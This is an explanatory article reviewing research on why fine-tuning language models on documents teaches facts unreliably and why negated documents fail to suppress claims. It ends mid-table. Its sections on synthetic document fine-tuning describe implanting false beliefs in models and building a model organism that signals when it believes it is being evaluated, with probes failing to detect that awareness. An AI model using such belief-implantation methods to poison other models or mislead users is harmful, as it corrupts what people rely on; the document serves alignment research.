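# Why fine-tuning on documents teaches language models little about the facts they state, and why negated documents fail to suppress those facts

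## Training on a document and asking about it afterwards

A large language model predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set during pretraining by training the model on an enormous collection of text. Anything the model can state without looking it up comes from pretraining, so it lacks knowledge of events after some date and of topics the collection barely covered.

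Training a model on documents that contain facts it lacks teaches it those facts less reliably than one would expect. The model can learn to reproduce the documents almost perfectly and still get questions about them wrong. It also often accepts a document's central claim even when the document plainly warns that the claim is false. Neither failure is universal, and training on a large, varied set of documents often teaches a fact well. The results depend a good deal on the training documents and on how someone questions the model afterwards.

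### Next-token loss

Training needs a number for how badly the model predicted. For documents, that number is the next-token loss. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, write it for a document d of n tokens as

L = −(1/n) · Σ log P(dₜ | d₁, …, dₜ₋₁)

At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next in the document, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average penalty over all positions.

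Take an invented claim: *Ilse Tarrow won the 2019 Halvern Prize*. There is no such prize and no such architect, so no model has met the claim before. Suppose, for simplicity, that each word is one token. An untrained model might then do something like this:

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| Tarrow | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| won | 0.02 | 3.91 |
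| the | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2019 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Halvern | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| Prize | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The average is 5.49. Researchers often report its exponential, called the perplexity, which is about 243 here. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

For each batch of text, a training program computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step that way. After enough epochs (passes over the data), the model might give "Halvern" a probability of 0.9 where it appears in the sentence, and the penalty there would drop from 9.21 to 0.11.

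### In the prompt or in the weights

Pasting the article into the prompt is a much easier way to get the winner of the Halvern Prize from a model than training the model on it. The model then computes its answer with the article among its inputs. Its weights don't change, and the next conversation starts without the article. After training, the model doesn't have the article when it is asked about the prize, so it has to produce the name from its weights with only the question as input.

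A model can answer far more questions about a document when the document is in its prompt than after being trained on it. Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods on 256 Wikipedia articles about films of 2023, using the smaller version of Llama-2, an open model from Meta. Before training on the articles, the model answered 9.5% of questions about the films correctly. With the relevant article in the prompt, it answered 72.2% correctly. After training on the articles, it answered 27.6% correctly without them in the prompt. Answers had to match the reference answer exactly, which is probably part of why the model scored well below 100% even with the article in the prompt.

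*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares context and weights by how many bits each saves when the model predicts an answer. For both, the expected saving splits into the information that the memory stores about the query, a general correction of the model's guesses that even an irrelevant text can bring, and a decoding loss. The decoding loss is the shortfall between the model's actual prediction and the best prediction its memory would allow. A score like 27.6% therefore doesn't show on its own whether the missing answers were never stored in the weights or were stored but not decoded.

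### Documents, question-answer pairs and continued pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of an existing model to predict the tokens of chosen texts. When the texts are raw documents, the loss averages over every token, as above. When they are question-answer pairs, Jiang and colleagues count only the tokens of the answer:

L = −(1/m) · Σ log P(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here q is the question and a is an answer of m tokens. For the pair "Who won the 2019 Halvern Prize?" and "Ilse Tarrow", the loss counts only the two words of the name. The model receives the question as input but is not trained to predict it.

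Many experiments train a model on documents and then test it with questions. In a typical case, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles. One article, about 30,000 characters long, covered the 2024 heat wave in Southeast Asia. It stated that Iba, in the Philippines, recorded a heat index of 53 °C on April 28, and a test question asked for that figure. After 40 passes over the articles, the model answered 11% of such questions correctly. The same model learned a tone of voice from sample chats well enough that a judge matched 96.3% of its responses to the intended tone. Zhao and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because a tone amounts to about five bits of information while the articles contained hundreds of facts, and because the tone test used prompts in the same style as the training chats.

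Continued pretraining uses the same loss as SFT on raw documents. It differs mostly in scale, and people disagree about how large a run must be to count. Zhao and colleagues worked with 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and reserve the term for far larger runs, where they expect different trends. Jiang and colleagues use it for training on the opening sections of 256 film articles. The amount of text and the number of times each fact recurs are therefore more informative about an experiment than its label.

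Experiments also differ in how many parameters they train. LoRA, a common way to train fewer, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed, adds the product of two thin matrices to give W + BA, and trains only B and A. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 64 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold about one million. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used that rank to study how firmly models hold implanted facts. It also tried a rank of 1, which did much worse after one pass over the documents but recovered after ten.

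### How researchers manufacture the documents

A recent or obscure fact may appear in only a handful of real texts, and an invented one appears in none. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) gets round this by having a language model write the training set. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out a procedure that later work has largely followed. Applied to the Halvern Prize, it would go like this:

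1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim holds: what the prize is, which building won it, who else was on the shortlist. Wang and colleagues call this the "universe context". The detail matters because a bare claim leaves its consequences open. Slocum and colleagues give the example of gravity following an inverse cube law, where one immediately wants to know whether the year changes length.
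2. Reduce the description to a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, have a model list types of document that might mention it, such as a newspaper report, a course syllabus or a grant application.
4. Expand each type into specific ideas. The newspaper report might become an interview with the carpenter who built the winning library's roof.
5. Generate several full texts from each idea.
6. Have a model criticise and rewrite every text, so that it reads more like a real document and agrees with the description from the first step.

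Wang and colleagues first reported that the last step, revision, made a large difference. They then found a bug that had kept the universe context from the model writing the drafts, so revision was repairing inconsistent drafts. After they fixed the bug, revision had a modest benefit.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 synthetic documents of roughly 500 tokens each. These 20 million tokens cost about $80 to generate. They also mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, excluding the tag from the loss. Without these measures, the trained model tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

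Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) give a larger and more recent example in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They generated 75 document types for each of 11 key facts about a fictional company and its models, then 40 ideas for each type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. The final set held 164,470 documents, about five per idea.

### One claim, three documents, three questions

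Here is how the invented claim looks in the kinds of training document that matter most for what follows.

| Kind of document | Example |
|---|---|
| Positive document | The architect Ilse Tarrow won the 2019 Halvern Prize on Tuesday for a timber library on the coast. |
| Negated document with a disclaimer | Notice: the article below is fabricated and its central claim is false. The architect Ilse Tarrow won the 2019 Halvern Prize on Tuesday for a timber library on the coast. |
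| Negated document with local negation | The architect Ilse Tarrow did not win the 2019 Halvern Prize, which went to another entry on Tuesday. |

A disclaimer leaves the false sentence intact and puts the denial elsewhere, while local negation changes the sentence itself. Disclaimers in experiments can be blunt. Slocum and colleagues began every document with one that described the document as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also listed which parts of the document were untrue.

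After training come the probe questions, put to the model with no document in the prompt:

- Which prize did Ilse Tarrow win in 2019?
- Who won the 2019 Halvern Prize?
- Did Ilse Tarrow win the 2019 Halvern Prize?

The three questions test different things, even if they look interchangeable to a person who has read the article. The first names the architect and the model must supply the prize, which is the order used in the positive document. The second names the prize and the model must supply the architect. The third needs only a yes or a no, so a model can get it right by luck. The first is also a bad question for a model trained on negated documents, because it assumes that the architect won.

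The natural score for positive documents is recall, the share of probe questions that the model answers with the fact in the documents. For negated documents, researchers usually want the belief rate, the share of answers that treat the target claim as true. Another language model generally grades the answers. "Belief" here refers to behaviour. Wang and colleagues define it loosely as behaving consistently with a fact across a wide range of contexts, and leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense.

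A linear probe, despite the name, involves no question to the model at all. It is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. To build one kind, researchers run the model on statements known to be true and statements known to be false, and record the activations h for each. They then take the difference between the two averages:

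w = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements)

A new statement counts as "represented as true" if its activations lie far enough along the direction w. Wang and colleagues derived their direction from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish, checked that it also worked on other kinds of simple statements, and then applied it to statements of the implanted facts.

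Such a probe can detect when a model gives an answer that it internally marks as false, which questions alone might miss. But probes can also fail. Donnelly and colleagues tried ten linear probes for a different property, whether their model had recognised that it was being tested, and none detected it reliably.

### Why researchers want this to work

The most obvious reason to train a model on documents is to add information missing from its pretraining data, such as facts that have changed since then or a company's private material. Users can instead paste the relevant document into each prompt, but they have to find it every time, so a model that could answer without it would be more convenient.

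Safety researchers also use SDF because they often need a test model (a "model organism") with a known, deliberately planted property, so that they can check whether their detection methods find it. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model on documents describing a fictional family of models that adds a section sign, §, to its answers whenever it believes it is under evaluation. The trained model then did the same, which gave the researchers a visible sign of a belief that is otherwise hidden. Wang and colleagues also propose replacing a model's knowledge of dangerous topics with false information, and planting beliefs that would lead a misaligned model to reveal its misalignment. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that SDF on documents in line with the company's written principles for its Claude models helped to reduce misbehaviour in tests designed to elicit it.

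Denials matter for all of these uses. A fact-check repeats the rumour it refutes, and a developer who trains a model on fact-checks presumably hopes it will learn that the rumour is false.

### The two puzzles

The first puzzle is why a model that can produce a fact after one wording fails to produce it after another. When Jiang and colleagues got their 27.6%, the model's perplexity on the articles had fallen to 1, so it had almost nothing left to learn about predicting them. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a starker case in a small model trained on the capitals of invented countries. All the training sentences had the form "The capital of X is Y". The model completed 99.5% of them correctly when given the opening words, but got none right when the same request was written as a list entry, "- Capital of X:".

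The second, opposite puzzle is why text that should teach a model to reject a claim teaches it the claim instead. Slocum and colleagues added blunt disclaimers to their documents, but these made little difference except for the most outlandish claims, even though the model could recognise the documents as false when asked about them directly.

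## How much models recall after training on documents

In published experiments, models trained on documents correctly answer from about one in ten questions about the facts in them to nearly all. The low scores mostly come from training on small collections of ordinary text, in which each fact appears once or a few times, while the high scores come from training on thousands of documents about a single claim.

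### Small collections of ordinary text

Other models have scored about as low as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which reached 11% after 40 passes over 259 Wikipedia articles. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on descriptions of 24 fictitious companies, about 84,800 tokens in all. They allowed up to 64 passes and kept the version that best predicted a separate validation set. On 689 test questions, Mistral-7B went from 6.8% before training to 13.6% after it, Llama-2-7B from 4.1% to 9.9%, and Qwen3-14B from 6.4% to 9.1%. The starting scores are above zero because a model can guess some answers.

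The trained model's wrong answers often resembled the right ones. Asked who founded DoodleDreamDelight Publishing, it named Emily Carter, a former graphic designer, instead of Emily Chen, a former kindergarten teacher. It gave another company's annual revenue as $15 million instead of $12 million. Perhaps the model had learned part of each fact and filled in the rest with something likely, though an untrained model might have guessed "Emily" too. Such answers count as wrong, so a model that scores 13.6% may still have learned something about the other 86.4%.

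More text about the same companies helped. Pulivarthi and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the descriptions, which increased the training set to about 397,000 tokens and raised Mistral-7B's score to 27.4%. With EntiGraph, in which a model writes about the relations between pairs and triples of entities in the source text, the set grew to about 833,000 tokens and the score to 36.1%. These additions changed both the amount of text and its variety, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered. Extra passes over the original text were no substitute, since the loss on validation questions reached its lowest point within seven passes and then rose sharply.

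### Articles against question-answer pairs

Zhao and colleagues suspected that their 11% result had several causes: the article format, its mismatch with the test questions, the number of facts, and the many figures among them. So they built a large grid of experiments to vary these separately.

| What varied | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or 4,000 |
| Kind of fact | Numerical, categorical or emotional |
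| Subject | A real entity, a fictional entity, or a persona for the model to adopt |
| Training format | Question-answer pairs, longer chats containing such a pair, role-play questions, Wikipedia-style articles, or reasoning problems |
| Test | Direct questions, casually worded questions, role-play questions, filling a gap in an article, finishing an article, or reasoning problems |

The experiments used nearly 700 models, all versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro or the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash trained with LoRA. The facts were invented and concerned obscure subjects. Each had two contradictory versions, and the one a model would learn was chosen at random. For example, a fictional Swiss referee called Gotthard Dietrich issued either 317 or 305 yellow cards in his career. A model could hardly have learned the right number in pretraining.

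Each set of 20 facts had about 200,000 characters of training text whatever the format, which came to roughly 100 articles or 777 question-answer pairs. The models were trained on this text 100 times over. The researchers discarded any test question that a model couldn't answer reliably with the relevant information in its prompt, so a wrong answer after training was unlikely to come from a badly written question.

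Models generally did best when the test resembled the training format. Surprisingly, articles were among the least effective formats on every test, and they did especially poorly on direct questions. Training on question-answer pairs worked better than training on articles even when the test was to fill gaps in articles. The pattern was the same for both sizes of Gemini.

The advantage of question-answer pairs on direct questions may be partly an artefact. The 777 pairs covered 20 facts, so a model saw nearly 40 questions about each, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some test questions may have closely resembled them. That resemblance can't explain why models trained on question-answer pairs also did better on the article tests. The amount of information can't explain it either, since the researchers kept it roughly equal between formats. They suspect that models have trouble recalling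 a fact learned in the middle of a long text, but they didn't test this.

### Numbers, quantity and reasoning

Numerical facts were harder to learn than categorical ones, such as which fossils are found near each other, and the gap was particularly wide after training on articles. The models nearly always gave a number of the right order of magnitude, but their wrong answers were rarely close to the correct value. In one case, the model answered 912 for the number of donors to a legal campaign, when the correct number was 578. Zhao and colleagues have no convincing explanation for why numerical facts were harder. Emotional facts, such as how a baker feels when the dough rises, were at least as easy to learn as categorical ones.

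Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, roughly along a power law, even though the researchers also increased the amount of training text and the number of passes. They ran each of the largest settings only once, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. Still, the decline suggests that a recipe that works for a company's product list may not work for its whole archive.

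The reasoning problems asked for something that didn't obviously involve the fact. In one example, a user asks how many Australian parliamentarians a High Commissioner might realistically meet in a four-year term. The model is supposed to use the invented fact that Brenton Browder met 107 of them. Models that could state such facts when asked directly often failed to use them here. Training on similar reasoning problems gave the best results on this test, but the scores were still fairly low, and it made the models worse at direct questions.

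This result probably overstates the weakness. The question doesn't mention Browder, and a sensible person who knew about him might still estimate the number another way. The researchers checked that the problems were solvable by putting the relevant facts in the prompt, which strongly hints at what to use. They acknowledge this difference.

### Whether facts differ in kind from tasks

Model developers often advise customers to use fine-tuning for style and format and to supply facts some other way. Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference between style and facts is only one of degree. Training a model to write in British English is much like training it to write as if it were British. A small further change would train it to act as an athlete who plays for England at the World Cup, and another would train it to act as if England had won. A model that always acts as if England had won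 has, for practical purposes, learned that England won.

A chain of short steps can add up to a large difference in difficulty, because each step adds information and the model at the end has to store a result that the model at the start didn't. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to ordinary factors, such as the amount of information and the training format, so they see no need for a separate rule that fine-tuning can't teach facts.

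Their best evidence is that models learned facts about a persona no more easily than facts about outside entities. If models were especially good at learning how to behave, they should have learned the persona facts more easily. But the researchers taught every persona through role-play questions, so the comparison didn't test whether articles can teach one. Donnelly and colleagues partly address this. Their model adopted the section-sign habit described in its training documents, so documents can teach behaviour as well as facts.

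The argument seems right about whether a given amount of text in a given format will teach a given fact, which is the question that matters to developers. It doesn't explain the difficulty with numbers, but that difficulty is a difference among facts rather than between facts and tasks.

### Reciting a document without knowing its facts

Low recall could mean that a model hasn't learned its documents well enough. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, tested this by measuring memory for wording and memory for facts separately. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events and outline the people, places and details of each in a structured form. GPT-4o then wrote documents from each outline in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It also wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers kept only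 the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer without seeing the document.

The researchers tested memory for wording by giving a trained model the start of a document and checking whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. They tested memory for facts with four-option multiple-choice questions. The models came from the Llama 3 and Gemma families, and each training batch was 5% fiction and the rest ordinary web text. When the researchers raised the share of fiction to 50% or 100%, the models seemed to start memorising the wording straight away, with no visible period of more general learning.

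At 5% there was such a period, lasting roughly the first 500 training steps, or fewer than five passes over the documents. During it, the models got better at predicting unseen documents about the same events. Their multiple-choice accuracy also rose, and more so in larger models. With further training, the models recited the training documents better but predicted the unseen ones worse. This fits the result for the 24 companies, where validation loss began to rise after seven passes. A very low training loss, like the perplexity of 1 that Jiang and colleagues reached on their film articles, is therefore poor evidence that a model will answer questions well.

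Training on the outlines alone raised multiple-choice accuracy least, although the loss on them fell almost to zero. A person would probably learn more easily from a list of facts than from blog posts. There were far fewer outlines than documents, so the models started seeing the same ones again much sooner, and the comparison can't separate the effect of low variety from that of heavy repetition.

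Kirchenbauer and colleagues left a third of the events out of training, yet accuracy on questions about those events rose almost as much as on the others. Training on web text alone didn't produce this improvement. Perhaps the models had learned what GPT-4o's invented events tend to look like, which helped them pick the most likely option. The events may also have overlapped more than the researchers intended. In either case, some of the improvement wasn't knowledge of particular facts. The same could be true of part of the rise from 6.8% to 13.6% on the fictitious companies.

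### Single facts in four kinds of exercise

Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, trained models on short exercises instead of long documents. They split reports of seven events, such as the 2024 Olympics and the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, into 126 short, self-contained facts. They turned each fact into four exercises: a question to answer, a blank to fill, a French sentence to translate into English, and a sentence to convert into JSON, a structured data format. Each model trained on one kind of exercise.

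The researchers tested the models with direct questions, reworded so that they shared nothing with the training questions except essential names. For broader questions that required applying the fact, they recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, then selected and refined one question per fact. Averaged over five models of modest size, the scores come out like this:

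| Training exercise | Direct questions | Range across models | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 53% | 45–61% | 24% |
| Filling blanks | 34% | 21–40% | 15% |
| Conversion to JSON | 20% | 7–29% | 16% |
| Translation | 16% | 12–22% | 12% |

Most of the models had scored 5–10% on these facts before training. (The paper gives 48% as the average for question answering, which doesn't match its scores for the individual models.) Larger models also scored higher. In the Qwen2.5 family, after training on question-answer pairs, the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 38% on direct questions and the one with 72 billion scored 72%.

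Jan and colleagues attribute the differences to depth of engagement, arguing that answering a question requires understanding, while translation only maps one string of words to another. Two simpler factors could explain most of the ranking without reference to understanding. First, the French sentence in the translation exercise already contains the whole fact, so the model can produce the English from its prompt and has little need to store anything, whereas a question or a blank omits what the model must supply. Second, the direct questions resemble question-answer training more than they resemble the other exercises.

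The drop from 53% to 24% on broader questions is harder to explain away, and it is consistent with the poor results on reasoning problems in Gemini. Models recalled even short facts in a favourable format much less often when asked about them indirectly.

### Forty thousand documents for one claim

Slocum and colleagues worked at a different scale. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on one false claim at a time, making a single pass over 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. They did this for 24 claims in four classes:

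- Events after the model's pretraining data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- False versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

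They then asked open-ended questions about each claim and had another model judge whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. The trained models' answers mostly fitted the false version, though less often for some of the blatant falsehoods. The contrast with 11% or 13.6% is striking because in three of the four classes the model also had to override something it had learned in pretraining.

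The claims about recent events are weaker evidence than the rest. The researchers started from surprising real events, and the false version was often that the event hadn't happened, so the untrained model already tended to agree with it. The untrained model also declined to answer about half of these questions, compared with a fifth after training, and the scores exclude refusals.

Acceptance depended heavily on the number of documents. Training on 500 had little effect, and models usually began to accept the claims somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. By 10,000, acceptance was high for the subtle falsehoods and the false versions of earlier events, while acceptance of the blatant falsehoods kept rising with more documents. Slocum and colleagues also tried repeating a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps. This worked well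 for the more plausible claims, but acceptance of one blatant falsehood dropped from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000.

When the researchers replaced the mixture of document types with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model accepted the claim about as often when asked directly, but applied it less well in other contexts. Attributing claims to well-known people and institutions, to make the documents look more credible, made no clear difference. Stating the claim plainly and consistently across documents helped more.

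The researchers measured each claim's plausibility before training by giving the model multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it assigned to the false option. For most of their tests, a simple curve based on that probability explained about 60% of the variation in acceptance between claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted acceptance less well.

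These results seem to contradict the finding that articles are a poor training format. Slocum and colleagues even found that documents worked as well as synthetic chats, or better. Scale probably explains most of the conflict. The Gemini experiments allowed about 10,000 characters per fact, or perhaps 2,500 tokens. Even after 100 passes, a model had processed only about 250,000 tokens per fact, compared with 20 million tokens for a single claim in the Llama experiment.

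The tests also differ in difficulty. An answer that gets the gist will pass when a judge only has to choose between a false version and a true one, but a model asked how many yellow cards a referee issued has to produce the exact number.

More recent work supports the view that acceptance depends on plausibility. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 copies of the smaller Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact, as a baseline for a method that takes less compute. They also report that blatantly false facts are hard to implant. The trained copies had become worse at telling real entities from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river. Some of the acceptance in such experiments may therefore come from a general tendency to treat things as real, as well as from learning the particular claim.

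### Results by quantity, variety and plausibility

The table covers only training on documents. It is ordered from the least text per fact to the most, as far as the studies can be compared.

| Study | Training text | Variety | Passes | Prior plausibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 259 articles, hundreds of facts | Ordinary articles | 40 | New events, nothing to contradict | 11% |
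| Jiang and colleagues, Llama-2 | 256 film articles | Ordinary articles | Until perplexity reached 1 | New films, nothing to contradict | 27.6%, from 9.5% |
| Pulivarthi and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 84,800 tokens on 24 companies | Original wording only | Up to 64 | Invented, nothing to contradict | 13.6%, from 6.8% |
| Pulivarthi and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 833,200 tokens on the same companies | Many texts relating the entities | Up to 64 | Invented, nothing to contradict | 36.1%, from 6.8% |
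| Kirchenbauer and colleagues, Llama and Gemma | Documents on about 66 events | Five styles | Fewer than 5 | Invented, nothing to contradict | Higher multiple-choice accuracy, even on events left out |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 | About 100 articles for 20 facts | Several rewrites | 100 | Invented, nothing to contradict | Well below question-answer training |
| Slocum and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | 2,000 documents per claim | Many document types | About 20 | Plausible to blatantly false | High if plausible; 50% for one blatant falsehood |
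| Slocum and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | 40,000 documents per claim | Many document types | 1 | Plausible to blatantly false | High if plausible; 80% for the same blatant falsehood |

Models recall least when the training set contains many facts, each worded in only one or a few ways, and they do even worse when tested on exact figures. Repeating the same text helps little with such a set, although it can work when a couple of thousand documents state a single plausible claim. Claims that contradict basic knowledge are also hard to teach, and even 40,000 documents don't always succeed. Recall also depends on what the model learned before the fact training. By changing only that earlier learning, Jang and colleagues raised recall from 0% to 97.7% on a form of request that didn't appear in the fact training.

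## What next-token training on a document rewards

The next-token loss averages over every token in a document, and only a few of those tokens belong to any one fact. A model can also learn to predict these few tokens in ways that don't help it answer questions later, such as copying a name from the previous paragraph. So a model can reach a very low loss and still answer questions badly.

### How little of the loss falls on the answer

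Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An article about the Halvern Prize is 500 tokens long, and four of them make up the name "Ilse Tarrow". All tokens count equally in the average, so the name gets 4/500 of the weight, or 0.8%. Names are hard to predict, so their share of the loss is somewhat larger. Suppose each token of the name has a penalty of 6 before training, while the other 496 average 2.5:

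| Part of the article | Calculation | Total penalty | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name | 4 × 6 | 24 | 1.9% |
| Everything else | 496 × 2.5 | 1,240 | 98.1% |

Nearly all of the loss comes from things like the style of a news report, the jury's quotes and the description of the building. A model that learned to predict all of that perfectly but learned nothing about the name would reduce its loss from 2.53 to 0.048 (a perplexity of about 1.05). It would still give each token of the name a probability of only 0.25%.

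A real training run probably wouldn't end like that. Once the model predicts everything else well, most of the remaining loss falls on the name, so further training teaches the model the name too. But the model may learn to predict the name from the wrong preceding words. That is less likely with a question-answer pair, because the name accounts for the whole loss and the question is the only text before it.

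### Copying from earlier in the document

An article about a prize will usually name the winner more than once. Suppose the second mention comes in the third paragraph:

| Place | Text just before the name | Penalty for the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | The architect | 24 |
| Third paragraph | The winner of the 2019 Halvern Prize, | 0.7 |

By the third paragraph, the name is already in the model's context, and language models are very good at copying. In this example, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the first token of the name, because the sentence could have continued in other ways, and 0.99 to each of the other three tokens.

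How much a token changes the weights depends on how badly the model predicted it. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is nearly 1 for each token of the name in the opening sentence, but only 0.01 for the last three tokens in the third paragraph. The third paragraph is the one that resembles the question "Who won the 2019 Halvern Prize?", because the name comes after the prize. Training therefore strongly teaches the model that "Ilse Tarrow" can follow "The architect", but teaches it very little about who won the prize.

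Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found a large effect of this kind. They wrote 75 short pieces of invented news, each with five multiple-choice questions about its consequences. One piece defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one of its questions asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4. A model with the news in its prompt wrote questions and answers about it, and the researchers then trained models from the Qwen 2.5 family on those pairs without the news. The training worked well, and in mathematics and coding the larger models did almost as well as they did with the news in the prompt.

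The researchers then put the news at the start of each training example, before the same questions and answers. The models learned almost nothing, whatever their size. Park and colleagues call this "contextual shadowing" and give much the same explanation as above: the model can already predict the answers from the news, so training on them teaches it little. They point out that textbooks and scientific papers routinely define something early and use it later.

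If earlier sentences make later ones easy to predict, training on them separately should help. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) report in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that splitting documents into single-sentence training examples often led to much better results, even after they accounted for the amount of data and the number of training steps. But splitting made plain fine-tuning worse on one of their datasets, a set of short articles about an invented hierarchy of animals and objects, perhaps because the sentences there didn't make sense on their own.

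Copying may also be part of why 40,000 different documents about one claim teach it so much better than a few articles do. The model can't copy a document's first mention of the claim from earlier in that document, and the text before that mention varies from one document to the next.

### Learning that names go together

Even the first mention of a fact can teach a model which words occur together rather than the fact itself. After enough sentences like "The capital city of France is Paris", a model may learn that "Paris" is likely to appear after "France" and "capital", without learning that Paris is the capital of France. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) tried to separate these two kinds of learning in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. Their models, such as Llama 3 8B, are now old, but the experiment is still one of the clearest on this point.

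The researchers invented countries with capitals and gave each capital an animal it was famous for. One training set stated every fact directly, in ten different wordings, while the other never put the answer next to the question. With real names, a passage in the second set might assign the colours red, green and blue to London, Paris and Rome, and then end by stating that France's capital is green, which implies that the capital is Paris.

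The colours changed from passage to passage, so memorising them did not help. A model that didn't know the capital of France could only guess among three colours for the final word, for a penalty of about 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3). To do better, it had to work out which city was the capital and then look up that city's colour.

After training, Zhang and colleagues measured two ratios:

comparison ratio = P(Paris | The capital city of France is) / P(London | The capital city of France is)

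negation ratio = P(Paris | The capital city of France is) / P(Paris | The capital city of France is not)

A model that has learned the fact should score well above 1 on both ratios. The models trained on direct statements had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, so they were about as likely to produce the capital after "is not" as after "is". The lack of negations in their training text does not seem to explain this, because the models trained on the colour passages did well on both ratios.

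The two versions of Llama 3 8B also did very differently on questions, with five worked examples in each prompt:

| Test | Example | Trained on direct statements | Trained on colour passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | The same, with four options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
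| Indirect question | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two facts combined | Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The strangest result is that the model trained on direct statements often failed multiple-choice questions about them, even though a person who can say that Copperton is famous for its lion can also pick "lion" from a list. A version with 70 billion parameters did even worse, at 42.5%, so the problem wasn't simply a lack of capacity.

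Zhang and colleagues argue that learning word associations keeps a model from learning the useful pattern. The associations are quick to learn and are enough to minimize the loss on direct statements, after which training no longer pushes the model to change. To test this, they reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their original weights after training, which removed most of the associations and raised the loss, and then trained again on the same text. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3% on multiple-choice questions and from 38.8% to 51.2% on questions that combine facts. Training only the lower third from the start didn't have this effect. On ordinary Wikipedia articles, however, resetting raised accuracy on questions that combine facts by only 2.1 percentage points, from 30.9% to 33.0%.

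The experiment doesn't fully establish two distinct forms of knowledge. The colour passages and the harder tests both require a model to look up a fact silently and then use it, so some of the advantage may come from practice. Zhao and colleagues' later finding that models do best when the test resembles the training format also suggests that practice helps. Either way, a model can reach the minimum loss on direct statements without learning to look up and use facts silently.

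### Storing a fact without being able to extract it

The distinction between storing a fact and extracting it comes largely from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, always in the same order: birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

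The models had memorised the biographies. They predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time, but correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the test half. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times did not do meaningfully better, and no choice of fine-tuning settings fixed the problem.

To find out what had gone wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the model's activations at different points in the biography. Just after the name, a classifier identified the employer only about 1% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy reached nearly 100% only at the word immediately before the employer. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date, in this city, who studied this subject, works at Meta" rather than "Anya Briar Forger works at Meta".

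The loss allows this because a model can predict a person's employer without using their name. The birth date and birth city come earlier in the biography, and together they almost always identify the person. There were 67,200 possible dates and at least 100 cities, which makes at least 6.7 million combinations for 100,000 people. But a question contains only the name. The birth date was the only attribute that always came straight after the name, and the models answered 33% of the questions about it correctly.

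Changing the biographies changed what the model could use:

| Biographies in training | Accuracy on questions about the test half |
|---|---|
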